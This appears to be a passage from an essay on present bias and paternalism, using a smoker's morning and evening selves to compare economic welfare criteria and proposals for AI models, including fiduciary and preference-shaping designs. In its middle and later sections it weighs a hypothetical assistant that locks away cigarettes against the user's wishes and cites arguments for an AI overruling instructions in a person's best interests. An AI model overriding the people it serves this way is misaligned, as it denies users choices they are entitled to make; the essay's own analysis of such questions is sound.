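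Gruber and Mullainathan's finding that higher cigarette taxes went with greater happiness among likely smokers looks like a bigger problem for Gul and Pesendorfer. They reply that people might also be happier some time after a painful operation with a small benefit, even if it wasn't worth the pain. The comparison fits people who have quit, since the worst is over for them, better than it fits continuing smokers, who pay the tax on every pack.

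Penalties provide a better test. In this model a penalty works like a tax, so nobody would volunteer for one that left the temptation in place. Yet some of the rickshaw drivers in Chennai gave up money for payments that depended on staying sober. Taken at face value, this counts against the claim that a higher price can only make people worse off. It doesn't count against Gul and Pesendorfer's broader principle of trusting people's choices about their own temptations, because the drivers' decision was one of those choices.

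Gul and Pesendorfer use a story to argue for treating the smoker as a single person. A man throws out his last packet and the next day visits a friend, who offers him a cigarette, which he accepts. The friend's spouse is angry. The friend replies that yesterday's self wanted to quit, but today's self was kind enough to visit. Hardly anyone would accept this excuse. Most people would say that the friend had harmed him, as Gul and Pesendorfer's model also implies. The story is a good objection to treating the selves as strangers with separate interests, but the long-run criterion also implies that the friend harmed him, so the story doesn't help to choose between that criterion and their model.

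Gul and Pesendorfer say their view leaves "no room for paternalistic intervention". On this view, a government may help people commit themselves in the ways they want, but it may not second-guess their choices.

### The contented smoker and the case against paternalism

A learner that corrects for bias can also be wrong about people who have none. Suppose it assumes a β of 0.5 for everybody, and a contented smoker values the pleasure of a cigarette at 6 and the harm at 5, without discounting the harm. The learner infers a harm of 10 from this person's behaviour in the mornings, and its assistant locks the packet away. Over the month the smoker loses the 26 cigarettes they would have smoked, each with a net value of 1 to them.

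The opposite mistake, leaving a present-biased smoker alone, leaves that person 104 worse off by the long-run measure. If p is the chance that the smoker is present-biased, the lock does more good than harm on average when 104 × p is greater than 26 × (1 − p), or when p is above 20 per cent. According to Rasmusen, O'Donoghue and Rabin made a similar argument in 2003, that taxes on unhealthy goods may hurt time-consistent people very little while helping others a great deal. Gruber reports that eight in ten American smokers say they want to quit. Some of them may only mean that quitting would be nice, but even half that share would be well above 20 per cent.

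This argument will not convince someone who rejects the long-run criterion, because the 104 comes from that criterion. Judged by morning preferences, the lock makes both smokers worse off by 26. The calculation also leaves out any dislike of having a machine lock up one's possessions, which a contented smoker could reasonably mind more than the lost cigarettes.

Critics of paternalism can add that people who want help can buy it. Gruber and Köszegi reply that markets supply self-control badly. If one firm sold an injection that made smoking painful, another would sell a drug to relieve the pain. A private contract not to smoke is hard to enforce because a court can't easily check whether someone has smoked. The savings account in the Philippines checked this with a urine test, so enforcement is less difficult than Gruber and Köszegi suggest, though few smokers took up the offer.

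Another worry is that higher prices burden poor smokers. Gruber estimates that a price rise of 10 per cent cuts smoking by about 10 per cent among the poorest quarter of Americans, so as a group they spend no more and are healthier. But a poor smoker who doesn't cut down pays more without becoming healthier.

The economist Robert Sugden takes the anti-paternalist position further. Bernheim and Rangel cite him as having rejected choice as a foundation for judging welfare because of the disputes over inconsistent choices. His 2004 paper, "Consumer Sovereignty Without the Assumption of Coherent Preferences", uses opportunity as its standard: people should be able to get what they might want, whether or not their wants are consistent. By this standard, offering the smoker a lock is good because it adds an option, but imposing one is bad. It also avoids the problem of the contented smoker, since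 nobody has to work out who is contented.

The aim of widening people's opportunities gives less guidance when the options affect each other. Selling a smoker a cigarette lock that won't open in the morning gives the evening self the opportunity to commit to not smoking, but takes away the morning self's opportunity to smoke. A lock that opens on request leaves the morning self free to smoke, but is of little use to the evening self. So even someone who only wants to widen people's opportunities has to decide whether a person may give up opportunities in advance, which brings back the conflict between the two selves.

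### What writers on AI conclude

Most of these criteria come from economists thinking about governments, which set one tax for millions of people. An assistant deals with one person at a time, can ask questions, and can treat different smokers differently. It also acts many times a day, so it can do each person more good or harm.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences can't be the final target for such an assistant. When a person's preferences change through learning, an assistant can aim at what the person would want if better informed. But they treat preferences that adapt to addictive surroundings as a different case, because the new preferences are no better informed than the old ones. Serving whatever the person currently wants would reward an assistant for changing those wants. Adding up the preferences of the person's past, present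 and future selves requires weights that nobody knows how to set, and it ignores what makes those selves one person.

Their alternative is to align the assistant with an ideal of what a good assistant does. A good assistant isn't certain that it knows what a person wants. It doesn't pretend that hard choices have an obvious answer, and it leaves them to the person. It also understands the person's values, which can take priority over immediate requests. These standards conflict when the smoker asks for cigarettes at eight in the morning. Respecting a hard choice suggests buying them, but putting values before requests suggests at least a reminder of last night's resolution. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say they have no definitive list of standards and that society will have to agree on one. That is reasonable, but it leaves the smoker's case unresolved.

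The law already requires fiduciaries, such as doctors and trustees, to act with loyalty and care in the interests of the people who rely on them. Benthall and Shekman (2023), in *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence*, set out how to build AI systems that meet these duties. They distinguish two legal readings of loyalty. Under the obedience model, the fiduciary follows instructions, and under the best-interests model, it uses its own judgement on the person's behalf. They note that some legal scholars prefer the second for complex technology, because users can't foresee all the consequences of their instructions.

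Benthall and Shekman are wary of inferring people's interests from their behaviour, since people may want a fiduciary when they can't act in their own interest. They suggest that correcting inconsistent plans may be a proper part of a fiduciary's job, and cite an argument that a fiduciary might even have a duty to be more patient than the person it serves. That goes further than correcting present bias, because a more patient fiduciary would also overrule a smoker who is consistently impatient and has never asked for help.

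The law sometimes avoids the problem by defining what a reasonable person would want. Trustees in many American states, for example, must invest as modern portfolio theory recommends, whatever their beneficiaries prefer. A similar standard for smoking would presumably be abstinence, so it would treat every contented smoker as mistaken. Benthall and Shekman acknowledge that such standards can hide real differences between people.

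Loyalty would help most when the smoker's interests conflict with those of the company that runs the assistant, for instance if the company earned a commission on cigarettes. It helps less with a conflict within the smoker, since the evening self and the morning self are both the client. Fiduciaries with several clients have a duty of impartiality, but Benthall and Shekman explain that this only stops them from being swayed by favouritism or their own interests. It doesn't determine how much weight each client should get.

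An assistant that simply follows orders still has to choose between the smoker's preferences, because it has to decide when an order takes effect. If it delivers cigarettes within the hour, the present-biased smoker orders them on about 88 per cent of mornings. If it needs a day's notice, the same smoker orders them about 2 per cent of the time. Delivery within the hour favours the smoker's morning preference, and requiring notice favours the evening one. The notice rule has the advantage that a contented smoker loses very little by it, since they can order each day's cigarettes the day before.

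Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, start from the fact that an assistant changes what people want, whether or not that is the aim. They point out that public-health workers already consider it legitimate to try to change people's wish to smoke, because misinformation and addiction help produce it. They want AI systems to influence preferences only in ways that people would endorse on reflection and that don't manipulate them. This is close to Frankfurt's test, applied to changes in preferences over time. But an assistant that talks to a smoker every day also influences the smoker's reflection. One smoker might come to endorse quitting and another might come to endorse smoking, each because of what their assistant said, so their endorsement can't by itself show that either influence was acceptable.
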